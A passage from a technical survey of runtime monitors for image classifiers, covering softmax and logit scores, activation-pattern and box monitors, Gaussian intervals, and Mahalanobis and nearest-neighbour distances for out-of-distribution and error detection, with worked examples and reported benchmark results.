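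An OOD monitor should accept the dog photograph, but an OMS monitor has good reason to reject it, since the named breed has about an even chance of being wrong. Softmax is useful for detecting ordinary errors because it takes into account how close the other classes' logits are, which the maximum logit ignores. This fits the strong results of the softmax baselines in the tests by Jaeger and colleagues.

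### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noticed that familiar images tend to have a higher top logit and lower remaining logits than unfamiliar ones. Their score, LogitGap, is the average distance between the top logit and the others. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)}, \ldots, z_{(K)}$,

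$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{j=2}^{K} \left(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\right)$$

The following table shows the scores for the two earlier sets of logits and for a third in which the least likely class has a logit of −6.

| Score | (4, 1, 0) | (14, 11, 10) | (4, 1, −6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.953 |
| The same at $T = 2$ | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.813 |
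| Entropy (high is suspicious) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 14 | 4 |
| Energy score | 4.07 | 14.07 | 4.05 |
| LogitGap | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither LogitGap nor the softmax output, so any advantage LogitGap has over softmax must come from other differences. LogitGap gives equal weight to the gap between the top logit and each of the others, whereas a class whose probability is close to zero has almost no effect on the softmax score. LogitGap also keeps growing as the gaps widen, even after the top softmax probability has rounded to 1.

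The formula is older than its name. Liang, Li and Srikant derived the same average in 2017 to explain why a high temperature helps. When $T$ is very large,

$$\max_i p_i(x; T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j \ge 2} \left(z_{(1)} - z_{(j)}\right)},$$

so the softmax score rises and falls with the average gap. LogitGap over all classes therefore ranks inputs as ODIN would with a very high temperature and no pixel step.

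Liang, Hou and colleagues introduce a version that uses only the $N$ largest logits. They argue that with many classes, the lowest logits overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images and add noise. They either set $N$ to 20% of the number of classes or estimate it from at most 100 familiar images. To estimate it, they create artificial outliers by mixing the features of those images and adding random noise, then pick the $N$ for which the average of the second- to $N$th-largest logits differs most between the familiar images and the outliers. On a 100-class task, results were stable for $N$ between 20% and 50% of the number of classes.

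LogitGap provably misses no more unfamiliar inputs than softmax does if the softmax temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. That bound is 18 for ten classes and 1,998 for a thousand. Ordinary softmax uses a temperature of 1, so the proof doesn't cover it, and the evidence for replacing it with LogitGap is experimental. Most of the experiments used CLIP, a pretrained model that classifies a picture by comparing it with the text of each class name. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar inputs missed at 95% acceptance, averaged over the unfamiliar datasets where there were several. The CLIP results use the fixed 20% rule.

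| Model and familiar classes | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 1,000 ImageNet classes | 78.8 | 77.5 | 81.6 | 75.2 |
| CLIP, 100 ImageNet classes | 49.9 | 46.7 | 52.5 | 44.2 |
| CLIP, 20 ImageNet classes, with 10 similar ones as novelties | 22.6 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 14.0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 37.2 | 48.2 | 48.3 | 34.9 |

LogitGap had the lowest miss rate in every row, and *Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) has since used it as the main score. But the improvements over softmax range from 2 to 9 points, and with 1,000 classes LogitGap still accepted three quarters of the unfamiliar images. It also was not the best monitor on every unfamiliar dataset. When the CIFAR-10 network received handwritten digits, ODIN had an AUROC of 95.2% and LogitGap 93.4%.

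In the CIFAR-10 row, energy's miss rate was 11 points higher than softmax's. Liu and colleagues used the same familiar data, but a different network and partly different unfamiliar images, and measured a miss rate of 33.0% for energy and 51.0% for softmax. In both experiments the AUROC of the two scores differed by a point or less, so the large differences in miss rate concern only one part of the ROC curve. An engineer cannot assume that energy will beat softmax on a new classifier without testing both.

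### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that a ReLU classifier becomes almost certain of some class if an input moves far enough in nearly any direction.

The proof starts from the fact that each layer of a ReLU network is linear, apart from a constant offset, as long as the same neurons are active (their ReLUs output more than zero). The network's logits are then $Vx + a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. There are finitely many patterns of active neurons, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

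Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are only finitely many, the line eventually stays in one region for good. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$th row of $V$. The class $k^*$ with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead of all the others at a constant rate, and its probability approaches 1:

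$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_{k^*}) \cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_{k^*}}} \longrightarrow 1$$

For instance, if two classes have logits of $2\alpha + 1$ and $\alpha + 3$, the top probability is 95% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.97% at $\alpha = 10$. The theorem requires that no two rows of $V$ are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a trained network.

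A higher temperature does not help, because it only divides the gap by a constant, so the input has to move further to reach the same confidence. By the same algebra, LogitGap over all classes grows without limit along the line, and so do the maximum logit and the energy score whenever $v_{k^*} \cdot x$ is positive.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, and average or max pooling. It does not cover networks with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer separately for each input. One such layer guarantees stable extrapolation, according to *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025).

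The theorem is also of limited use for natural images, because pixel values have a fixed range and multiplying them by a large $\alpha$ soon takes them outside it. Hein and colleagues state that the theorem "does not directly apply" to this bounded domain, but they showed that the construction can still produce high confidence on noise there. They scaled up random noise until their classifiers were 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. After they brought the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7% of these noise images still received a confidence above 95%.

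The same CIFAR-10 classifier did become less confident on photographs of unfamiliar things, averaging 0.80 on house numbers and 0.95 on its own test images. Softmax confidence separated the two sets with an AUROC of 85%, clearly better than guessing, but it missed 78% of the house numbers when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the test images. Pearce and colleagues examined such failures on standard image benchmarks and attributed them less to extrapolation than to unfamiliar images whose final-layer features overlap with those of the training images. The theorem proves that dangerous inputs exist, but it does not show how common they are among real photographs.

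### Data, cost and access

Maximum softmax probability needs no hyperparameters and no training data, as *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) notes. The same is true of entropy, the maximum logit and energy at $T = 1$. An engineer still needs some images to set the threshold, which is the only number the finished monitor stores. At run time, the monitor adds only a few operations per class to the classifier's normal computation.

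These scores also work when the engineer cannot see inside the classifier, for example because a supplier provides it as a remote service. The engineer can compute softmax and entropy scores from the probabilities alone. The same is true of LogitGap if the service reports the probabilities precisely enough, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The maximum logit and energy scores require the logits.

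ODIN lacks most of these advantages. It takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each image instead of one forward pass, and the backward pass requires access to the network's weights. Despite the extra computation, ODIN can still detect fewer unfamiliar images than plain softmax. On the ResNet-50 that Liang, Hou and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN missed 63.8% of unfamiliar images, while plain softmax missed 37.2%.

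In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) compared 16 post-hoc scores on five classifiers and found the logit-based ones the most consistent across architectures. They also point out that the logits contain only the part of the penultimate features that the final layer uses. An unfamiliar image that produces confident logits therefore passes every monitor that reads only the logits or softmax output, even if the rest of its activations look nothing like those of the training images. Some methods alter the activations before computing the energy score, and others check the hidden layers directly.

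## Monitors that check activation ranges and patterns

Researchers in formal verification built monitors that check the hidden layers directly. For each class, the monitor stores a region of activation space that contains the activations of the training images.

The usual construction has four steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished network and record the activations of one or more hidden layers, usually close to the output.
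2. Drop the images that the network misclassifies and sort the rest by class.
3. For each class, compute a compact description of a region that contains all the recorded activations.
4. At run time, look up the region of the predicted class and accept the prediction if the new activations lie inside it.

An image with the activations of a typical 7 therefore passes only if the network also classifies it as a 7. The monitors differ mainly in how they represent the region.

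### On/off patterns

The coarsest description keeps one bit per neuron, which is 1 if the ReLU output is above zero and 0 otherwise. Four neurons with outputs of 0.7, 0, 1.3 and 0 give the pattern 1010. Single bits were used to save memory, according to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024).

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) stored the patterns of each class in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit after another and merges branches that lead to the same answers. Looking up a pattern takes at most one step per neuron, however many patterns the diagram holds.

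A new image of a known class often produces a pattern that isn't stored but differs from a stored one in only a bit or two. The monitor therefore also accepts any pattern within a Hamming distance of $\gamma$ from a stored one, meaning that at most $\gamma$ bits differ. If the stored pattern is 001, then $\gamma = 1$ adds 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and $\gamma = 2$, the monitor accepts 821 patterns for a single stored one.

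To choose $\gamma$, Cheng and colleagues increased it step by step on labelled validation images and checked how often a rejected prediction was wrong. One of their networks read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and misclassified 1.19% of them. For 10,000 digits, their percentages work out as follows:

| $\gamma$ | Predictions rejected | Errors among them | Share of all 119 errors caught |
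|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% |

Widening the region made each alarm more informative, but at $\gamma = 2$ the monitor missed 100 of the 119 errors.

For German traffic signs, the monitor covered only the stop sign and 21 of the 84 neurons in the layer. Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 3 cut the share of images rejected from 33% to 4.6% and raised the share of those rejections that were errors from 10% to 55%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 240 images, with 11 rejected at $\gamma = 3$, of which six were errors. Neither test included unfamiliar classes.

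The restriction to 21 neurons reflects a weakness of decision diagrams, which become impractical beyond about 200 variables. Cheng and colleagues kept the neurons that most influence the class's score, as measured by the gradient. In the last hidden layer, this gradient is the weight between the neuron and the class. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a later version that stores the patterns in an array instead of a diagram, and a graphics processor compares a new pattern with all of them in parallel.

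Other later monitors replaced the yes/no check with a score. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) combined each neuron's output with its influence on the decision and outperformed 21 earlier methods on three benchmarks.

### Boxes around clusters

An on/off pattern ignores how strongly a neuron responds, so outputs of 0.1 and 40 look the same. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead store the smallest and largest value each neuron takes on the training data. These ranges form a box. For $d$ neurons, the box needs $2d$ numbers, and checking an input against it takes at most $2d$ comparisons.

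Suppose a layer has two neurons and four training images of one class produce the activations (1.0, 2.0), (1.4, 2.6), (3.0, 0.5) and (3.2, 0.9). A single box around these points runs from 1.0 to 3.2 for neuron 1 and from 0.5 to 2.6 for neuron 2. It accepts the point (2.0, 1.5), although that point lies in the gap between two pairs of training points. An on/off monitor also accepts it, because both neurons are on in all five points, giving the pattern 11.

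Clustering removes the gap. A box around each pair gives these ranges:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 1.0 to 1.4 | 2.0 to 2.6 |
| Box B | 3.0 to 3.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 |

The point (2.0, 1.5) is in neither box, so the monitor rejects it. But the monitor also rejects (1.42, 2.3), which is only 0.02 outside box A and could easily come from an ordinary image. Enlarging box A by 10% around its centre would include this point, while it would have to be four times its original size to include (2.0, 1.5).

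Henzinger and colleagues cluster with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres. They add clusters one at a time until the next one improves the fit by less than a fraction $\tau$, so a small $\tau$ produces many small boxes. When the monitor covers several layers, it accepts a prediction only if the check passes at every layer.

In their main experiment, they trained networks on some classes of four image datasets and used the remaining classes as novelties. On MNIST with five known and five new digits, enlarging every box by 9% removed all false alarms, though they determined this value from the test images. They also rebuilt the boxes with the test images of the known classes included. This necessarily removed the false alarms, and the monitor often detected almost as many novelties as before. This suggests that many false alarms arose because too little data had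 left the boxes too small.

Boxes were also faster to check. A box monitor on four layers processed 10,000 digits in 2 seconds, against 17 seconds for on/off patterns on one layer. On a layer of 84 neurons, the on/off monitor's decision diagram ran out of memory at 8 GB. But the boxes took longer to build. On MNIST, the clustering alone took 159 seconds, while building the on/off monitor took 48.

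Octagons are more precise than boxes because they limit pairs of neurons as well as single neurons, but they did not work better. Octagons took 121 seconds on one layer, and boxes on four layers detected more novelties with fewer false alarms, although the extra layers may explain part of that advantage.

### How often an unenlarged box rejects a familiar input

The false-alarm rate of a box follows from a short calculation. Take one neuron and assume that its values on $N$ training images and one new image are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each of the $N+1$ values is equally likely to be the largest, so the new value exceeds all the others with probability $1/(N+1)$. It is the smallest with the same probability, and therefore falls outside the training range with probability

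$$p = \frac{2}{N+1}$$

The box accepts the new image only if all $d$ neurons stay in range. If the neurons are independent, the false-alarm rate is

$$P(\text{false alarm}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{N+1}\right)^d$$

With 5,000 training images and 128 neurons, the rate is 5%. With 500 images and 512 neurons, it is 87%.

Neurons in one layer usually depend on each other because they respond to overlapping features of the image. This dependence does not change the average number of neurons out of range per image, which is $2d/(N+1)$, or 0.05 in the first case and 2.04 in the second. But if several neurons tend to leave their ranges on the same image, fewer images have violations and the false-alarm rate drops. If all neurons rose and fell together, the rate would be that of a single neuron, 0.04% in the first case and 0.4% in the second.

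The rate cannot exceed $2d/(N+1)$. In the first case this limit is 5.1%, so independence gives nearly the highest possible rate. In the second case the limit is above 100% and gives no information. In that case an engineer has to measure the rate on images not used to build the network or the monitor.

Two other assumptions matter in practice:

- ReLU outputs are not continuous, because many of them are exactly zero. If a neuron was off for at least one training image, no new value can fall below its range. If this holds for every neuron, the rates drop to about 2.5% and 64%.
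- The network has already been fitted to the training images, so new images may produce less typical activations. The CIFAR-10 networks of Henzinger and colleagues reached 99% accuracy on training images but only 71% to 95% on test images. The formula is then too optimistic.

Clustering makes the problem worse because each box is built from fewer images. With 128 independent neurons, splitting 5,000 images into ten equal clusters raises the rate at which an image's own box rejects it from 5% to 40%, although a neighbouring box may still accept it. Henzinger and colleagues had fewer than 1,000 training images per class for the traffic signs, so they raised $\tau$ from 0.07 to 0.3, which gives fewer clusters, and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

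### Boxes from correct and incorrect predictions

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, also use the training images that the network misclassifies. For each predicted class, they build one set of boxes from correct predictions and another from incorrect ones. The monitor then has three possible verdicts:

- **Accept**, if the activations lie only in a box from correct predictions.
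- **Uncertain**, if they lie in boxes of both kinds.
- **Reject**, if they lie in no box from correct predictions.

When a monitor gives many uncertain verdicts, either the boxes are too large or the network does not separate its right and wrong predictions in that layer. Shrinking the boxes helps only in the first case.

Wu and colleagues measure how much empty space clustering removes by dividing the single large box into a grid, with as many intervals per side as there are training points. The two-neuron example has four training points, so its grid has 16 cells. Boxes A and B touch three of them, so the clustering coverage is 19%. Coverage shrinks quickly as neurons are added. With 10 neurons, a box half as wide as the large one in every direction covers only about a thousandth of its space.

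The main experiment used a digit classifier with 99.24% test accuracy and 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of $\tau$. The monitors were tested on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. Building them took 2,473 seconds, and testing them took 85 seconds. At the output layer, they raised few false alarms but missed many unfamiliar images because most boxes were too large. Reducing $\tau$ caught more of these images, and correct acceptances usually began to fall only when $\tau$ was below 0.1. Choosing $\tau$ separately for each class gave a higher F1 than using one value for all.

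Uncertain verdicts were rare on the digits, and a small $\tau$ usually removed them. This is only weak evidence that the network separates right from wrong predictions well, because at 99.76% training accuracy it misclassified only about 144 of the 60,000 training images, or about 14 per class. Wu and colleagues also warn that a very small $\tau$ can produce single-image clusters, whose boxes accept only that image's exact activations.

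### Allowing for small changes to the input

Enlarging every box by the same percentage ignores how the network responds to small changes in an image. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, instead calculates the necessary margin from the network's weights. False alarms caused by slight changes in daylight on a laboratory race track motivated this method.

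The engineer picks a layer before the monitored one, or the input itself, and sets the largest change $\Delta$ allowed in each of its values. An algorithm then computes bounds on the values the monitored neurons can take. Suppose a neuron computes $\max(0, 2x_1 - x_2)$ and a training image gives $x_1 = 1.0$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, so the output is 1.5. With $\Delta = 0.1$, the output lies between $2 \times 0.9 - 0.6 = 1.2$ and $2 \times 1.1 - 0.4 = 1.8$. The box must contain this whole interval, not just the value 1.5.

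The same bounds work for on/off patterns. If a neuron's interval includes values on both sides of zero, the monitor accepts either bit. Cheng also allows two bits per neuron, which divide the neuron's values into four intervals. In the two-neuron example, cut-offs at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for neuron 1 put 2.0 in an interval that no training point reached, so a two-bit monitor would reject (2.0, 1.5).

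The monitor provably raises no alarm if every value in the chosen layer is within $\Delta$ of the corresponding value for some training image. This guarantee concerns only false alarms. The computed intervals may be wider than the true ones, which can let more unusual inputs through.

On the race track, the network produced waypoints for a vehicle instead of class labels. The new construction reduced the false alarm rate from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice stayed "roughly the same" but gives no figures for it. Some other monitors had no false alarms but rarely raised a warning.

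### Gaussian intervals and votes

A single extreme training image can stretch a box, because the box has to contain every value. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2021), in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, use the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each neuron for each class. The accepted interval is

$$[\mu - 2\sigma,\ \mu + 2\sigma]$$

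If a neuron's values follow a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of them fall inside its interval. A monitor that required all 128 neurons to be in range would accept only 0.14% of familiar images, assuming the neurons are independent. The monitor instead counts the neurons that are in range and rejects an image if there are too few.

The Gaussian assumption is only approximate. For an arbitrary distribution, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 75% of values fall within two standard deviations of the mean, and guaranteeing 95% requires about 4.5 standard deviations. Cheng and colleagues recommend this more conservative rule in their 2023 tutorial. The error matters less when engineers use real images to set the required number of votes, since they can measure how many familiar images pass.

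Hashemi and colleagues compared their Gaussian monitor with a box-based monitor on the same four datasets that Henzinger and colleagues used. They adjusted the votes until false alarms made up a similar share of each monitor's alarms. The Gaussian monitor then detected a similar or larger share of novelties in most cases, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-10. Both monitors sometimes detected few novelties or raised many false alarms.

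Intervals for single neurons ignore how the neurons vary together. In the two-neuron example, the means are 2.15 and 1.5, so the point (2.0, 1.5) looks typical even though it lies in the gap between the clusters. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) solves this by clustering first and then computing Gaussian intervals for each cluster. With these intervals, the point gets no votes from either cluster.

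They tested the combination only on wrong predictions and set each monitor to accept 90% of correct predictions on ordinary images. The table shows the percentage of errors that the 2021 monitor and the new one with three clusters caught.

| Source of errors | CIFAR-10 classifier, 2021 monitor | CIFAR-10 classifier, clustered | Traffic-sign classifier, 2021 monitor | Traffic-sign classifier, clustered |
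|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 10.8 | 21.7 | 41.1 | 49.9 |
| Changed contrast | 20.0 | 32.4 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| Blur | 5.0 | 17.0 | 28.7 | 38.7 |
| Images from the other dataset | 19.0 | 39.0 | 70.3 | 75.0 |

Rejecting 10% of all images at random would catch 10% of the errors. On CIFAR-10, the 2021 monitor was therefore no better than chance on ordinary errors and worse than chance on blurred images. The monitor with clustering caught roughly twice the share of ordinary errors but still missed almost four fifths of them. The two monitors used different layers, so clustering may not account for the whole gain.

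### Choosing the layer, the clusters and the margin

Later layers usually work better, but there is no reliable rule. On MNIST, the 2021 Gaussian monitor detected 45% of novelties from the fifth layer and 74% from the eighth. Monitoring layers five to eight together raised detection to 80%, but also raised the share of alarms that were false from 6.4% to 9.8%. For Wu and colleagues, the output layer worked best on digits, but the fourth-to-last layer was usually better on clothing.

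The best layers to monitor also depend on the kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) added convolutional layers to a box monitor that had used only the penultimate layer. With four such layers, the AUROC rose from 92.5% to 95.5% for far OOD images on CIFAR-10 but fell from 79.6% to 76.2% for near OOD images on CIFAR-100. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which differ between datasets but not much between similar objects.

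The BBAS monitor counts how many neurons or channel summaries fall outside the nearest box for the predicted class. In the two-neuron example, (1.42, 2.3) scores 1 and (2.0, 1.5) scores 2. A variant sums the distances to the box instead, which separates the points more clearly, with scores of 0.02 and 1.1.

A graded score makes much smaller clusters possible. BBAS uses about $\sqrt{N}$ clusters for $N$ training images of a class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class, so each class gets 70 clusters of about 71 images. By the formula above, a familiar image would break about 14 of 512 neuron ranges in the box of its own cluster. A yes/no monitor would therefore reject nearly every image, but counting broken ranges still works if unfamiliar images break many more. More clusters improved results on CIFAR-10 but slightly worsened near OOD detection on CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class.

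On CIFAR-100, BBAS reached an AUROC of 88.0% for far OOD images, against 77.8% for the highest softmax probability. For near OOD images, the softmax probability did better, with 80.3% against 77.5%. The region of the predicted class is a poor reference when the classifier gives no class a clearly higher probability than the others. Yahiaoui and colleagues closed most of the near OOD gap by averaging BBAS scores over all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.

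Monitoring fewer neurons takes less computation and, by the false-alarm formula, produces fewer accidental violations. On CIFAR-10, Hashemi and colleagues' 2024 monitor caught 21.7% of ordinary errors with all neurons, 17.7% with the most influential 75% and 19.6% with the most influential 25%. It caught more errors with 25% of the neurons than with 75%, which suggests that differences of a few points are partly noise.

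An engineer can use held-out images to make the remaining choices. If many familiar images fall just outside the boxes, a larger margin or fewer clusters will help. Henzinger and colleagues attribute familiar images falling far outside the boxes to insufficient training data, which a small margin cannot fix.

### What the stored region guarantees

A box or pattern monitor is constructed to accept every correctly classified training image used to build it, whatever the distribution of the data. This guarantee requires the deployed system to reproduce the activations exactly, since a rounding difference can push an extreme value past the boundary it set. Gaussian intervals give no such guarantee because they are designed to exclude rare values.

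An alarm proves that no image used to build the region produced the same activation pattern. Cheng and colleagues call this a "sure guarantee" and argue that it makes certification easier than a statistical claim would. The alarm does not prove that the prediction is wrong, and in their stop-sign test, 45% of the rejected predictions were correct even at the widest setting.

Henzinger and colleagues also prove that a monitor raises no false alarms if its region has "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class could enlarge the region. Nobody can confirm convergence from a finite set of images, so an engineer still has to estimate the false-alarm rate.

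There is no corresponding guarantee for accepted inputs. Most of a box with many neurons is far from any training image, and an unfamiliar image may land there. An unfamiliar image may even produce the same activations as a training image, and then no choice of clusters or margin in that layer can separate the two images.

The boundary of the region can still support a proof about the rest of the network. In the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues, a verifier takes the box as its set of possible inputs and tries to prove that the later layers cannot produce an unsafe output from any point in it. This is much easier than verifying the whole network. At run time, the monitor checks whether the activations are in the box. If they are, the proof rules out the specified unsafe outputs, but it doesn't show that the earlier layers interpreted the image correctly.

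## Monitors that measure distance or reshape activations in hidden layers

Distance scores are graded, unlike the output of a basic box monitor, and some also account for how neurons vary together. Reshaping methods keep a logit-based score, usually energy, but change the penultimate layer's features or the final layer's weights before computing it. Nearly all the experiments on these monitors measure how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar images, not how well it detects ordinary errors.

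### Distance to the class means

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from a mean, relative to how much the training data vary in that direction. Suppose the features of one class have mean (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first direction, 0.25 in the second and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The first point is one standard deviation from the mean, which is common, while the second is four standard deviations away.

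Mahalanobis distance also depends on the correlation between features. If both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the squared distance from the origin is 1.05 for the point (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1), although a box from −1 to 1 in each direction contains both points.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a monitor. From the features $h$ of the training images, the engineer computes the mean $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which averages the spread around the class means. The score is the squared distance to the nearest mean, and a high value is suspicious:

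$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The justification for treating the features as Gaussian is that if every class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. The reverse does not follow, so a softmax classifier can have features that are far from Gaussian. Lee and colleagues supported the assumption indirectly, by showing that assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the classifier itself.

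On a CIFAR-10 network that received images of house numbers, the plain distance missed 45.5% of them at 95% acceptance, compared with 67.5% for softmax and 13.5% for ODIN. Adding a small pixel step like ODIN's alone cut the miss rate to 7.7%, and using a weighted sum of distances from several layers alone cut it to 8.6%. Both together cut it to 3.6%.

### Subtracting a background distance

The plain distance often does badly on near OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) looked for the reason in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* by splitting the squared distance into one term per eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Each term is the squared displacement in that direction divided by the variance there. When a CIFAR-100 network received CIFAR-10 images, those images lay clearly further out only in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The other directions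 added about the same amount to the distance for every image, which masked the difference.

Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, regardless of class:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c \,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c) \;-\; (h - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (h - \mu_0)$$

Suppose two equally large classes have means (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a variance of 1 in both directions. Pooling them raises the variance in the first direction to 10 and leaves it at 1 in the second. An unfamiliar image at (0, 0), halfway between the classes, is at a squared distance of 9 from the nearest class mean. A familiar image at (3, 3) has the same distance, although it is unusual only in a direction that does not distinguish the classes. Subtracting the background distances, 0 and 9.9, gives relative scores of 9 and −0.9, which clearly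 separate the two images.

The subtraction can also make the relative distance miss an image that is extreme only in directions the classes share. For example, a point at (3, 10) has a plain squared distance of 100, but its relative score is again −0.9.

Using the relative distance instead of the plain one raised the AUROC on the CIFAR task from 74.9% to 81.0%, just above the 80.1% of softmax. On a task with unfamiliar bacterial or other genomic sequences, the AUROC rose from 53.1% to 69.0%. The gain mostly disappeared for a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, where the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative one 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning removes most of the uninformative directions.

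Another repair adjusts the covariance matrix. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025), this raised the average near-OOD AUROC from 68.8% to 79.8% in tests with a ResNet-18.

### Covariance estimates and feature length

A ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate features, so their covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. If the sample of training images is small, some directions appear to have almost no variance, and inverting the matrix gives them too much weight. A direction with a true variance of 0.01 and an estimated variance of 0.0001 gets 100 times too much weight. With fewer images than features, the matrix has no inverse.

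More data does not help if the Gaussian model is wrong. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared the lengths of real feature vectors with those the model predicts. With around a thousand features, vectors from one Gaussian should all have nearly the same length. In many networks the real lengths varied far more, both between classes and within them, so the distance depended mostly on length. Images with short feature vectors got low scores, marking them as familiar even when they were not. Many unfamiliar images had short vectors, and the monitor often accepted black or single-colour pictures for this reason.

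Their repair is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score:

$$\hat{h} = \frac{h}{\|h\|_2}$$

Scaling each feature vector to length 1 before measuring distance removes differences in magnitude, so (8, 2) and (0.8, 0.2) both become (0.97, 0.24). Across 44 ImageNet classifiers, this scaling lowered the average miss rate at 95% acceptance from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the normalised distance was the best of 16 scores on 30 of them. On the transformer SwinV2-B, the plain distance missed more than a tenth of the images in 10 of 17 sets of artificial noise pictures, while the normalised distance did not miss that many in any set.

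Normalisation raised the miss rate for three classifiers. The rate rose from 49.5% to 52.0% for a ResNet-50, and by 2.6 and 2.9 points for two ViTs whose feature lengths already matched the Gaussian model. An engineer can check for such a match before normalising by drawing vectors from the fitted Gaussians and comparing their lengths with those of the training features.

### Distance to the nearest training images

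A class mean is a poor summary of a class that forms several clusters. The four training points from the box example, (1.0, 2.0), (1.4, 2.6), (3.0, 0.5) and (3.2, 0.9), form two pairs. Their squared Mahalanobis distances from their common mean range from 1.5 to 2.5. The point (2.0, 1.5), in the gap between the pairs, has a squared distance of 0.12, so it looks more typical than any training point. But its nearest training point is 1.12 away, whereas every training point has a neighbour within 0.73.

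Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, built a monitor on this idea. They normalise the features to length 1 and use the distance from the new vector $\hat{h}$ to the $k$th nearest training vector $\hat{h}_{(k)}$:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \|\hat{h} - \hat{h}_{(k)}\|_2$$

With $k$ above 1, one odd training image cannot make an unfamiliar image next to it look familiar. The chosen values were $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 1000$ for ImageNet. Normalisation was essential, and lowered the miss rate by 61 percentage points on one ImageNet network.

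On CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours missed 29.2% of unfamiliar images, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance. The advantage was smaller for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where nearest neighbours missed 54.7% on average and energy missed 58.4%. Nearest neighbours did far better than energy on texture photographs, missing 10.9% against 53.7%, but worse on photographs from Places365, missing 78.2% against 64.9%. In the same experiments, nearest neighbours missed only 38.5% on ImageNet when the network was trained with a different objective, which pulls images of the same class together, so an engineer who cannot change the classifier cannot count on that figure.

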